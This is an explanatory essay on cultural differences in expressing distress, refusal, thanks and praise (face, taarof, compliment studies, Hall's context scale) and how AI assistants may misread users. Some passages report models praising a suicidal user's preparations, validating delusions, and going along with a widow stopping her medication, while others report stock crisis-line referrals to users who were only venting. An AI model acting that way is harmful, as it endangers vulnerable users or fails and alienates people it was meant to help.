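# Cultural differences in expressing distress and affirmation, and how AI assistants read them

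## What a listener has to work out beyond the words

People differ in how they show that they are suffering, pleased, willing or unwilling, and some of these differences follow culture, language and community. AI assistants are conversational products built on large language models, which developers train largely on English text. Yet most of OpenAI's users use its products in other languages, according to the company's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Localization*. Assistants may therefore misread people who do not express themselves as English speakers do, and might see distress in people who are all right, though this is a hypothesis.

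Suppose a user wants help wording an email that asks for another week off after a death in the family. The assistant asks how they are holding up, and they reply, "I'm fine, don't worry about me." This may be true, in which case the user wants the email and should get it. It may be a polite reply that people give near-strangers however they feel, in which case the assistant should let the subject go. Or the user may be doing badly and unwilling to say so. A good listener would then write the email and also give them a chance to say more, perhaps by asking who else is around this week. To tell these cases apart, the assistant has to consider the situation, what the user wrote earlier, and what people in the user's community usually mean by such a sentence.

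### The basic terms

Pragmatics is the field of linguistics that studies how context influences meaning (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*). Its central notion is implicature, a meaning that the speaker does not state but expects the listener to infer. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a simple example: Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan understands at once that she is not going, although she has not said so.

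Grice explained this with a cooperative principle. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to contribute to the conversation by being truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Alan assumes Barb is answering his question and knows that going to a party is not work, so he takes her reply as a no. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have meant only that she was going to work. Barb could also have cancelled the implicature by adding that she might get away early.

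A speech act is what someone does by saying something. For example, "Can you open the window?" is worded as a question about ability but is usually a request. Face is the public self-image that people protect, in themselves and in others, when they talk. A guest who disliked the food might protect the cook's face by saying "I couldn't eat another bite." In irony, a speaker means something other than the literal words, often the opposite. In the encyclopedia's example, a truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells a dispatcher that the weather is lovely, and a dispatcher who took this literally would not expect a delay.

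Deflection turns attention away from one's own trouble by minimising it, joking or changing the subject. A similar case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, where a man who feels terrible answers "How do you feel?" with "How do I look?" Affirmation covers agreeing, accepting, approving, thanking and saying that one is well, as in "Yes, that suits me." "I'm fine" is an affirmation when taken literally, but it is also a deflection if the speaker is miserable.

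Culture matters because much of this inference depends on habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think even conversational implicatures can be conventional in the way that clothing is, meaning that they are common practices that could have been different and that new speakers pick up from older ones, often without instruction. If so, someone can know every word of a language and still draw the wrong conclusion because they learned another community's habits. Communities may differ in how much they leave to shared context, which Edward Hall described as the contrast between high-context and low-context communication. They may also differ in their idioms of distress, the recognised local ways of expressing suffering.

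### Misses and false alarms

A listener can miss distress that is there or raise a false alarm by seeing distress that isn't. A listener who only lowers the amount of evidence needed before worrying will miss fewer people in distress but bother more people who are fine.

When an assistant misses a user's distress, the user gets no help and sometimes gets encouragement. In one scenario from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a user preparing for suicide mentions having set the utilities to auto-pay, written down passwords and put documents in a folder for a niece. Models praised this as practical and responsible. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compared explicit and veiled versions of simulated conversations with delusional users. In the veiled versions, models confirmed delusions more readily, and their average score for offering safety interventions was 1.55,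 compared with 2.89 in the explicit versions. The comparison tested wording rather than culture, so it supports the hypothesis only if some communities veil distress more than others.

False alarms reduce trust. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI products that support caregivers, counts it as a failure to refer someone who is only venting to 988, the American crisis line. Someone who was only being polite and gets a helpline number in reply also loses some face, and may well say less next time. Even people who need help can find the stock referral useless. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, complained that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent never called, and went to sleep. That was a real crisis, but a reply that frustrates people in crisis is unlikely to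 be more welcome to people who are fine.

The same model can underrate distress in some posts and overrate it in others. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compared models' ratings of online posts with those of in-group readers, people judging posts from their own community. In-group readers agreed that one post containing self-harm language showed mild distress, but a model treated it as a routine question about benefits and rated it as showing none. Models also overrated the distress in other posts, in one case citing the phrase "existential crisis" as a sign of profound and continuing distress. Because such errors can cancel out, the average rating could look accurate even when individual users get the wrong response.

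### Where an assistant's norms come from

A model learns language by predicting very large amounts of text, and it picks up the habits of the people who wrote that text. Developers' technical reports seldom give a detailed breakdown of the languages in the training data, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model generate 100,000 random passages and counted the languages, assuming that a model's output resembles its training data.

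| Source | Estimated share of English |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% |
| Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages | 43.0% |

For Llama 2, whose developer did publish a breakdown, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 to 0.80. So the figures are decent guesses, but they cover only models whose weights anyone can download.

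In the same work, models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese rose with the total computation spent on training, in whatever language, while their scores on questions about Japanese culture tracked the computation spent on Japanese text. The fit was loose, and quiz questions about Japan do not test whether a model can recognize a Japanese speaker's refusal. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more English training will by itself teach a model other cultures' conventions.

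Within English, the training data also skews American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched training data for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. American forms predominated in all six collections of pretraining text and in all 21 datasets for later training stages. In the data that teaches models which answers people prefer and which are safe, the American share was 80.94%. Counting spellings such as "color" and "colour" gives a rough idea of whose writing is in the data, but not of how those writers turn down an invitation. Still, British conventions have long been standard in the schools and newspapers of India and Nigeria, so even the English of a user there may be far from typical of the training data.

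The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, brings in human judgement. People compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes these people as paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors. Their identity, beliefs and cultural background affect the labels they give. Outsiders can rarely check who they are, because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes, little information is available about the annotators behind most such datasets.

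Selecting annotators for agreement may narrow the pool further. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-3, an early model, who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%). The example is old, but the problem is general. If raters from two communities hear "don't worry about me" differently, choosing raters who agree discards one of the readings. It is possible to recruit more broadly. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but apart from five Japanese workers who had lived abroad, the annotators were international college students, who are unlikely to be representative of the places they came from.

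For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to sensitive prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, which excludes many of the people whose conventions are in question. OpenAI then used a researcher and an automated procedure to look for changes to its written rules that would fit the rankings better. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to attend to indirect suicidal intent, which the automated procedure missed.

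Those written rules are the remaining source of norms, and the large developers write one set for everyone. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that the rules of its Model Spec "apply everywhere our models are deployed", and that local versions may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. The rules include defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. The same document acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation.

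Anthropic's January 2026 policy for its general-access models, *Claude's Constitution*, relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to attend to the user's wellbeing without paternalism, and to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. They warn against training it on a rule such as always recommending professional help when emotions come up, because the model might learn more broadly to protect itself at the user's expense.

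Neither policy prescribes Anglophone manners for the user. A single standard, such as responding to what the person most plausibly means, can suit a user in Lagos as well as one in Ohio. But the assistant has to judge which meaning is most plausible, and where the policy gives no guidance, that judgment comes from the training text and the raters. The policies are less neutral about the assistant's own manners. OpenAI counts directness among its default norms of interaction, and Anthropic's policy rules out white lies, including falsely saying that one loves a gift, which many people would regard as ordinary courtesy.

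### Knowing, recognising, acting

The claim that assistants have Anglophone norms is too vague to test as it stands, because it could refer to several different failures. Suppose that in some community "don't worry about me" is a courtesy, and a caring listener is supposed to ask again. An assistant that doesn't ask again may not know the convention (a failure of knowledge), may know it but not recognise that this user follows it (a failure of recognition), or may recognise this and still send the usual reply (a failure of action).

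Knowledge is the easiest to check, because one can ask the model directly. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models of the same size on their knowledge of taboos. Accuracy was consistently higher for the English-speaking, Protestant European, Catholic European and Confucian zones, and substantially lower for Orthodox Europe and for West and South Asia. The gaps therefore do not simply separate Western from non-Western cultures.

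The best-known evidence on recognition comes from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Using multiple-choice questions in several languages, the researchers compared English prompts that named the user's country with prompts that only implied it by being in the local language. Naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 in the worst case, Bengali on one small model. Larger models had smaller gaps, and adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

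Because the design scores only the answer, it cannot show whether the models noticed whom they were talking to. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested inferring the user's background separately from using it, in English conversations with cues to ten countries. Leading models reliably inferred the background but failed to use it unless told to reason about it. In a small follow-up with translated conversations, the language alone made the inference nearly trivial, yet the models still failed to apply it. Some of what looks like poor recognition is therefore probably a failure to use what the model has inferred.

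It is easier to work out that a user is from Nepal than whether they follow a particular Nepali custom. *CCBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing the harder task, using health queries in which a persona only implies whether they follow a norm. Models were good at leaving a custom out when the persona seemed to avoid it, but poor at accommodating it when the persona seemed to follow it.

Models can also recognise a problem and still respond badly. In the taboo study, two models correctly identified a taboo and then broke it in more than 48% of cases, by the study's measure. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined why models abandon a correct answer about a country's customs when the prompt states a false norm, for instance that people there open gifts immediately. Much the same happens with distress, even where no foreign convention is involved. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a simulated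 widow in Vermont who has stopped taking her blood pressure medication. The model's own assessment noted a clear intention to die, but its reply went along with her. Across a much larger set of English conversations, *DistressBench* (2026) found that models that had recognised a crisis still gave inadequate guidance on resources 35.3% of the time, mostly because it was incomplete or generic.

This makes the hypothesis harder to test. If an assistant correctly judges that a Bengali speaker is in danger but still responds badly, the cause may have nothing to do with her language or culture, and the only way to find out is to compare her case with a matched one in English. The cause also affects the remedy, because more text from a community may help a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but would do little for one that has it and fails to use it.

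"Culture" here means tendencies within groups. Researchers mostly sort people by country or language because those are easy to record, but both are rough proxies, and Veselovsky and colleagues call language a noisy one. A country holds many communities, and individuals depart from the habits of their own. An assistant that relied heavily on group tendencies would risk stereotyping people. When the same researchers named the user's country in story-writing prompts, the stories became more alike and more stereotyped. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) found a similar problem with distress. When users disclosed a marginalised identity, several models attributed the distress to circumstances tied to that identity, without evidence from the user. The study recommends that systems distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters, and asserting that it explains the distress.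 Guidelines written by clinicians reduced the unsupported explanations, but the models also engaged less with the user's identity.

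## Comparative studies of refusing, accepting, thanking and praising

In the late 1970s, linguists began comparing how communities make requests, apologise and refuse. Much of what they know comes from one kind of questionnaire, the discourse completion test, which describes a situation and asks people to write down what they would say. An item might read: "Your flatmate had friends round last night and left the kitchen filthy. You have guests coming at seven and need to cook. You say: ..." Researchers give translations of the same item to speakers of several languages.

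To compare the answers, coders pick out the words that make the request and set aside the rest, such as the flatmate's name or the explanation about the guests. "Clean up the kitchen" counts as direct. "Could you clean up the kitchen?" counts as conventionally indirect, because English speakers recognize the question as a request. "The kitchen's in a bit of a state" counts as a hint, because the flatmate has to infer the request. Coders also record softeners such as "possibly" and "I was wondering".

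The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper reported in 1989, made this the standard procedure. Its members collected requests and apologies in languages including Hebrew, German, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish and varieties of English. In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, House and Kádár credit the project, which House helped to run, with the first systematic way of comparing speech acts across languages.

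Conventional indirectness was the most common level overall. *Request strategies across languages* (2013), a summary of this research, reports that speakers of Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish used it in over half of their requests, and Australians used it much more often. The Australians were the least direct group. About 90% of their requests were indirect, including hints, according to *Australian English Requests*, a page from the language-teaching centre CARLA.

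A direct request can be polite. House and Kádár note that English speakers ask "Can you open the window?" where Chinese speakers may use an imperative, literally "Help me open the window". Leech and Larina write in *Politeness* that a Russian imperative with the word for "please" is polite enough for strangers. Languages don't differ in every situation, however. *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (2009) compared English, German, Polish and Russian answers to one widely used scenario and found strong agreement on conventional indirectness. For an AI assistant, a blunt message is therefore weak evidence of anger or agitation, especially from someone writing in a second language.

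### Weighing a threat to face

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed the most influential explanation of why people bother with all this. In their theory everyone has a negative face, the wish to be free from imposition, and a positive face, the wish for approval. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request threatens the hearer's negative face and a criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. Speakers judge how serious the threat is and choose their wording accordingly. The weight of an act x is

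W(x) = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R(x)

where D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act counts as in that culture.

The bereaved employee's emailed request for another week off shows how the terms add up, with each scored from 1 to 5 for illustration. The employee knows the manager slightly, so D is 3. The manager can refuse, so P is 4, and a second week is a lot to ask, so R is 4. The weight is 11. If the employee works for an aunt in the family shop, D falls to 1 and P perhaps to 3, and the weight is 8. Asking to borrow the first manager's stapler also has a weight of 8, because D and P stay at 3 and 4 but R is only 1.

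Brown and Levinson ranked the ways to carry out a face-threatening act. A speaker can make a request baldly ("Give me next week off"), add warmth and fellow feeling, leave the hearer a way out ("I was wondering whether it might be possible ..."), hint ("I'm not sure how much use I'd be next week"), or say nothing. They predicted that people would go further down this list as the threat grew. Telling a near-stranger that one is not coping also threatens face, so the theory predicts hints and silence about distress in communities where that threat is great, but it does not identify those communities.

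Adding the three terms is probably the weakest part. Holtgraves and Yang found in 1992 that when one term is very large, the other two matter less or not at all, so people asking an enormous favour are polite to friends and strangers alike. The ranking also has exceptions. Blum-Kulka's Israeli respondents rated hints to a superior as less polite than a more direct request, since having to work out what somebody wants is itself a burden.

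The deeper objections came from Japan and China. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued that Japanese speakers care less about protecting a private territory than about their place among other people. One of her examples is the sentence "Today is Saturday", which a Japanese speaker can end with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu* depending on who is listening. The speaker has to choose even though the statement threatens nobody. Another example is *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a polite formula for meeting someone that imposes on them by literally asking them to treat the speaker favourably.

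Sachiko Ide used such cases to distinguish volition, which is politeness that a speaker chooses in order to get a message accepted, from discernment (*wakimae*), which is conformity to what the situation requires. Ide thought that Brown and Levinson had mostly described volition. Gu made a related argument about Chinese in 1990, treating politeness as something society demands of individuals. Under one of Gu's maxims, self-denigration, speakers should belittle themselves, and it is impolite not to.

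Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, accepts that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms, but rejects Matsumoto's claim that the wish to preserve one's own territory is "alien" to Japanese people. Japanese speakers soften a criticism by phrasing it as a negative question, roughly "May it not be that you are too overjoyed?", much as English speakers say "I don't think John's plan is good" when they mean that it is bad. Pizziconi considers these devices similar, but thinks the cultures differ in what counts as losing face and how openly people must attend to it. Usami found in 2002, from recorded conversations, that Japanese speakers often drop honorific endings even with seniors and strangers, which also counts against a strict version of Ide's view.

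In *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture*, Kiyama and colleagues tested Brown and Levinson's politeness formula with 110 Japanese students. The students imagined, for instance, that a coworker had left a window open and the rain had ruined an expensive chair. The coworker either defended or blamed themselves, and the students chose whether to agree, disagree or not respond. The situation and the coworker's attitude affected their choices more than the coworker's age or familiarity did. The researchers concluded that the formula applies to Japan.

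That is too generous. The result does show people adapting to circumstances instead of basing their reply on the other person's rank. But Ide's evidence comes from honorifics, and a choice between agreeing and disagreeing doesn't involve them. Power and distance also mattered least in this study, which makes it odd support for a formula in which they are two of the three terms.

Leech and Larina think the divide between Eastern and Western politeness is exaggerated. They propose one general strategy of placing a high value on what belongs to the other person and a low value on what belongs to oneself. On this view, Gu's self-denigration is an especially strong form of something English speakers also do. The same strategy can still produce opposite behaviour. An English speaker may invite someone to dinner and add that they shouldn't worry if they have other plans. Leech and Larina say this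 can sound insincere to a Russian, who would expect a warm invitation to be insistent, such as "Come to my birthday party. It's mandatory." They rely more on chosen examples than on counts. Even so, some users may hear indifference when an assistant politely offers to listen "only if you feel like it."

### Answering praise

Accepting a compliment means agreeing that one deserves it, which puts agreement in conflict with modesty. Ma argued in 1996 that, in Chinese manners, a host who accepts praise of her cooking implies that she spent hours on it, which makes the guest feel guilty. In Chen's 1993 written completion test, Americans accepted 39.3% of compliments, while Chinese speakers in Xi'an accepted 1.0% and rejected 95.7%.

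For years this was the standard contrast. In 2010, Chen and Yang repeated the test with younger students in the same city, who accepted 62.6% of compliments, well above the rate for the Americans in Chen's original study. *Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses* (Jia, 2026) gathers these and many later figures, including two sets from Beijing (Xia and Wang, 2019; Xia et al., 2021).

| Study | How the researchers collected responses | Accept | Deflect | Reject |
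|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (1993) | Written test | 1.0% | 3.4% | 95.7% |
| Chen and Yang (2010) | Written test | 62.6% | 28.3% | 9.1% |
| Xia and Wang (2019) | Written test | 56.1% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| Xia and Wang (2019) | Spoken test | 64.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Xia and Wang (2019) | Naturalistic experiment | 47.9% | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| Xia and colleagues (2021) | Natural talk, two people | 43.5% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
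| Xia and colleagues (2021) | Natural talk, third person present | 17.6% | 41.6% | 28.0% |

Some rows fall short of 100% because people also replied in other ways or not at all. Part of the change between the first two rows comes from the coding, since Chen counted explanations as rejections in 1993 and as deflections later. Recoding them as deflections lowers the 1993 rejections to 76.9%, but the shift is still very large. Chen and Yang attribute it to Western influence on students. They may be right, but the counts do not test that explanation, and the last two rows suggest that people still respond modestly in front of others.

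Attitudes to rejecting compliments also differ by region. Work by Spencer-Oatey and Ng and a later study by Spencer-Oatey's group found that Hong Kong Chinese judged someone who rejected a compliment more favourably than British people did, but mainland Chinese did not. The rule "Chinese speakers reject compliments", which a model may have learned, was therefore truer of Xi'an in 1993 than it is of many Chinese speakers today.

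In 2019, Jia also tested how people judge these replies. Jia had 512 English majors at Chinese universities each read about a student, Xiaohong, who accepted, deflected or rejected a compliment. They rated acceptance the most appropriate, at 3.43 out of 5, against 2.92 for deflection and 2.81 for rejection. Jia chose English majors because they have had more contact with Western manners than most people, so the ratings probably overstate how welcome acceptance is in China generally. The preference disappeared when the compliment was about Xiaohong's English.

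Before giving their ratings, the students wrote down why they thought Xiaohong had answered that way. When she rejected the compliment (in one version by saying that she had done terribly), 173 of 187 readers thought she was being modest. When she deflected it, for instance by saying that her speech was just okay, only 108 of 188 thought so, and others thought she lacked confidence or really believed she had done badly. The students more often read the rejection as a courtesy, even though someone who took the words literally would worry more about it.

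Self-criticism can mean something different when it follows a compliment. If an assistant praises a user's essay and the user replies that the essay is awful, the user may just be being polite, in which case a paragraph about self-esteem would respond to distress that isn't there. This explanation doesn't apply to a user who opens a conversation by saying that everything they write is awful, because they have no compliment to decline.

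According to Leech and Larina, Russians give compliments less often than the British do, and in plainer words. A British teacher might tell a mother that her daughter is "a genius" and "absolutely fantastic", which would normally sound excessive and insincere to a Russian, for whom "Everything was very tasty" is already real praise. English understatement can also be misread. "Not bad" can mean anything from tolerable to excellent, and "not too bad" in answer to "How are you?" reveals very little about how the speaker feels. A listener used to enthusiasm will hear such a speaker as disappointed or low unless they know how that person sounds when pleased.

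### Saying no, and saying yes without agreeing

Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz published the best-known comparison of refusals in 1990. They gave a completion test to Americans, Japanese people answering in Japanese, and Japanese people answering in English. The Americans tended to begin with something positive, such as "I'd love to", and then gave a specific excuse. The Japanese respondents more often began with an apology, gave vaguer excuses, and adjusted their refusals more to whether the other person ranked above or below them. Those answering in English carried over much of this pattern from Japanese.

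Jia reports that less proficient Chinese learners of English similarly continue to reject compliments when speaking English. So a message in fluent-looking English can still follow another language's conventions, and an assistant that infers the conventions from the language of the message will sometimes choose the wrong ones. Vague excuses are especially easy to misread. "I have some things to deal with" may be a complete and courteous refusal, or a deflection by someone who is in trouble and hopes to be asked about it.

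Agreement is harder to read than refusal, because the same word can accept a proposal or merely show that the listener is following. Japanese *hai*, which dictionaries translate as "yes", often has the second meaning. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives an office example. Asked whether a report will be ready by five, an American who expects to miss the deadline might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might reply "It is possible", which looks like agreement when translated literally. The paper uses this as an illustration and does not measure how often it happens. It adds that American workers may mistake a Japanese "maybe" for a yes.

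Thanking someone for a compliment doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. In a 2021 study, Culpeper and Pat classified 64.1% of Hong Kong students' replies to compliments as acceptances, mostly because the students said thank you. They attributed this to a sense of obligation more than to agreement with the praise. Japanese speakers often express thanks with *sumimasen*, an apology for the trouble they have caused, so a translated apology may not indicate guilt.

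When an assistant suggests calling a doctor and the user replies "Yes, thank you, I'll think about it," the user may intend to call or may be politely closing the subject. The reply alone does not show which, so an assistant that treats the matter as settled may misread them. Asking when they might call, or whether anything would make it difficult, gives them another chance to say whether they intend to.

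### Taarof

In Iran, the custom of giving a polite answer that may differ from the real one is called *taarof*, and it follows a recognised sequence. One person offers something and the other declines, whether or not they want it. The first insists, the second may decline again, and after more insistence the second accepts or the first lets the matter drop. The first has then shown generosity and the second restraint, so neither looks mean or greedy. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian recognises the formula and insists on paying, but a foreigner may thank the driver and get out without paying.

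The first refusal is therefore a ritual refusal, which etiquette requires whether or not the speaker wants what is offered. If a boss getting up for coffee offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. But the ritual does not apply to every offer. If an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers it round, a chief executive who declines may seem disrespectful.

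According to Gohari Sadr and colleagues, Persian speakers tell a sincere offer from a formal one by the roles of the two people, the setting, what came before and the opening words. They say that speakers learn to weigh these cues through years of immersion and correction. An offer repeated after two refusals is more likely to be sincere, and so is an offer of tea that the host has already poured. A guest can also ask the host to stop the *taarof*, although saying that one is not doing *taarof* can itself be part of it.

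Even insiders find *taarof* difficult. The researchers gave 30 written scenarios to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people of Iranian background raised with less of the language) and 11 non-Iranians. Where etiquette called for *taarof*, the native speakers gave the expected response 81.8% of the time, the heritage speakers 60.0% and the non-Iranians 42.3%. No language model they tested with the English scenarios scored higher than the non-Iranians in these cases. Where *taarof* was out of place, the three groups were much closer, at 90.9%, 87.3% and 81.8%. The groups are tiny, but their order fits the idea that the skill comes with exposure. The heritage speakers' results are also a warning that someone with an Iranian name and family may not follow the custom.

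Initial refusals of gifts are also part of Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette. People might refuse comfort in the same way, saying "No, no, I don't want to trouble you" but expecting the listener to ask again. This is a guess by analogy, because the scenarios concern matters such as fares, drinks, gifts and compliments, and nobody in them is in distress. If this is right for some users, an assistant should not always take the first "no" as final. A second offer that is easy to ignore seems a sensible compromise.

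### Written answers and recorded talk

Most of these findings come from what people wrote about imaginary situations. This method lets a researcher describe the same kitchen and the same flatmate to hundreds of people in five languages, change only the flatmate's rank, and compare the answers. Waiting for comparable events to occur naturally would take years. Written answers are also decent evidence of what people think they ought to say, which is close to what a convention is.

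A written questionnaire is weaker evidence of what people actually say. Its bias isn't constant, so researchers can't simply correct for it. Xia and Wang's Beijing students rejected about 10% of compliments on paper and about 20% in the naturalistic experiment, which could mean that people present themselves as more modern on paper. In Yuan's 2002 study of Chinese speakers in Kunming, however, acceptance was lower in the written test (7.0%) than in natural talk (15.6%). The presence of a third person changed the Beijing figures more than the choice between paper and speech did, an effect that can't be measured with a questionnaire that leaves out the audience.

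A single written turn also cannot show how an exchange unfolds. *Taarof* takes several rounds, and a spoken refusal often begins with a pause or a change of tone before any words. Respondents also have nothing at stake, since their answers cannot leave them hungry or harm their relationship with a friend or manager. This is a particular weakness in studies of distress, because fear of the consequences is one of the main reasons people express it indirectly.

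Naturally occurring data has its own difficulties because the situations are never quite the same. Hofweber studied real workplace emails in English between people of different language backgrounds and found that they were highly direct overall. Senior employees were more direct than junior ones, as Brown and Levinson would expect, but the pattern varied with the writers' language background and gender. These influences are hard to separate using emails alone because senior and junior staff also write about different things. House and Kádár therefore consider elicited and naturally occurring data equally important.

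In form, the completion test resembles a chat with an AI assistant more closely than a recorded dinner party does, because people type to an assistant, without tone of voice and usually without an audience. But respondents to the test imagine talking to a flatmate, a boss or a friend. None of these studies examined whether an Iranian user does *taarof* with a machine, or whether a Chinese student feels any need to be modest in front of one.

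## Surveys and experiments on high-context and low-context communication

Refusals, compliments and *taarof* each follow their own rules, and knowing the rules for one helps little with the others. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall offered a simpler approach by placing whole cultures on a single scale from high-context to low-context. Researchers who test language models, including some who built Korean and Chinese benchmarks, still refer to this scale.

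### Where the scale came from

Hall set out the distinction between high-context and low-context communication in *Beyond Culture* (1976). A high-context message puts little into words because most of the information is in the setting or already known to the listener, while a low-context message puts nearly everything into words. In *Understanding Cultural Differences*, Hall and Hall repeat the original comparison between twins who grew up together and two lawyers in a courtroom, who need more words.

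*From Class to Culture* (Oliver, 2016) quotes Hall's remark that a high-context person "will expect others to know what's bothering him" and so sees no need to explain. Korean has a word, *nunchi*, for a listener's skill at working out what a speaker leaves unsaid. If an assistant waits for a high-context user to name the problem, the user may never do so.

Hall and Hall counted the Japanese, Arabs and Mediterranean peoples as high-context, and Americans, Germans, Swiss and Scandinavians as low-context. They placed the French well above the Germans and Americans on this scale. They reasoned that people with close ties to family, friends and colleagues keep one another informed, and so need little background when they talk. They acknowledged that individuals differ, but thought it helpful to know which side of the scale a country falls on.

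Much of the Halls' evidence is anecdotal. Japanese colleagues once asked them at short notice to suggest participants for a conference. The Halls first asked what the conference was about, and the organisers took this for obstruction. The story is believable, but one misunderstanding isn't enough to establish where a country falls on a scale from high to low context.

The scale is also hard to refute. French executives assessing an unfamiliar business ask to see everything, which looks like low-context behaviour. The Halls call this an apparent paradox and explain that high-context people want to draw their own conclusions from the details. By that reasoning, the French count as high-context whether they ask for very little information or a lot.

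Oliver objects mainly to extending the contrast from messages to nations. More than a decade before Hall, the British sociologist Basil Bernstein drew a similar contrast between a "restricted code" that relies on shared assumptions and an "elaborated code" that spells meaning out. One of Bernstein's examples was a boy at a dance hall who opens a conversation with "Bit crowded-n'it?" Bernstein thought that everyone uses restricted code in some settings, such as combat units and groups of teenagers, and that social class affects who also learns the elaborated code. Hall mentioned Bernstein's work but wrote mostly about whole cultures, usually nations, and said little about class, region or gender. But Hall noticed that Japanese speakers sometimes switch to a pointedly explicit style with one another, which a single score for Japan would hide.

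### Two reviews of the evidence

Later writers turned Hall's examples into ranked lists of countries. In 2008 Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles that business and technical communication journals had published between 1990 and 2006. Articles on intercultural communication cited Hall's scale more than any other theory. Few researchers had tested its claims, however, and their results often contradicted them, especially on directness. Cardon called the theory appealing but "unsubstantiated and underdeveloped".

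Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond culture or beyond control*, found that most research using the country lists rested on inadequate evidence and that the findings often contradicted one another. They judged the classifications "flawed or, at best, very limited".

A weak list of high-context and low-context countries could survive if researchers use it to interpret their results without testing it. Suppose a researcher calls Japan high-context because an earlier paper did, finds that Japanese and German advertisements differ, and attributes the difference to context. The result looks like support for the list, although the researcher never measured context. The two reviews show that the lists are a poor guide to how two countries differ, though not that countries communicate alike.

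### Asking people how they communicate

One better approach is to measure communication style directly. In *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values*, Gudykunst, Matsumoto and colleagues (1996) gave a questionnaire to 753 university students in the United States, Japan, Korea and Australia. It included 158 statements about communication, such as "I communicate in an indirect fashion", which the students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers built eight scales from statements whose ratings correlated with each other in all four countries. They also measured self-construal, which is how much students saw themselves as independent individuals and how much as members of a group.

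The table gives average scores on five of the eight scales. The last two columns give the share of the variation between students accounted for by country and by self-construal.

| Scale | US | Japan | Korea | Australia | Country | Self-construal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks indirectly | 3.41 | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.48 | not significant | 13% |
| Infers what others mean | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.67 | 4.77 | 3% | 16% |
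| Is sensitive to others | 5.04 | 5.09 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 3% | 33% |
| Is open about oneself | 4.29 | 4.02 | 3.68 | 3.95 | 5% | 5% |
| Likes silence | 3.63 | 3.04 | 3.18 | 3.78 | 12% | 5% |

Japanese and American students described themselves as equally indirect. The Americans gave themselves higher ratings than the Japanese did for working out what others mean, and were more at ease with silence. Hall's work would lead readers to expect different results on all three measures.

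Openness fits the usual picture better. Its statements include "I readily reveal personal things about myself", so it is the scale closest to telling somebody about distress. The Americans scored 0.61 points higher than the Koreans, which is a difference (d) of about 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random American is more open than a random Korean is

P = Φ(d / √2) ≈ 67%

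where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about one pair out of three, then, the Korean is the more open of the two.

Gudykunst and colleagues concluded that self-construal predicts communication style better than country does. Their results support this for most of the scales, but the two predict openness equally well, and country predicts silence better. Some of self-construal's advantage may come from the method. The students described themselves and their communication style on the same questionnaire, and someone who has just claimed to be independent may also want to claim to be direct.

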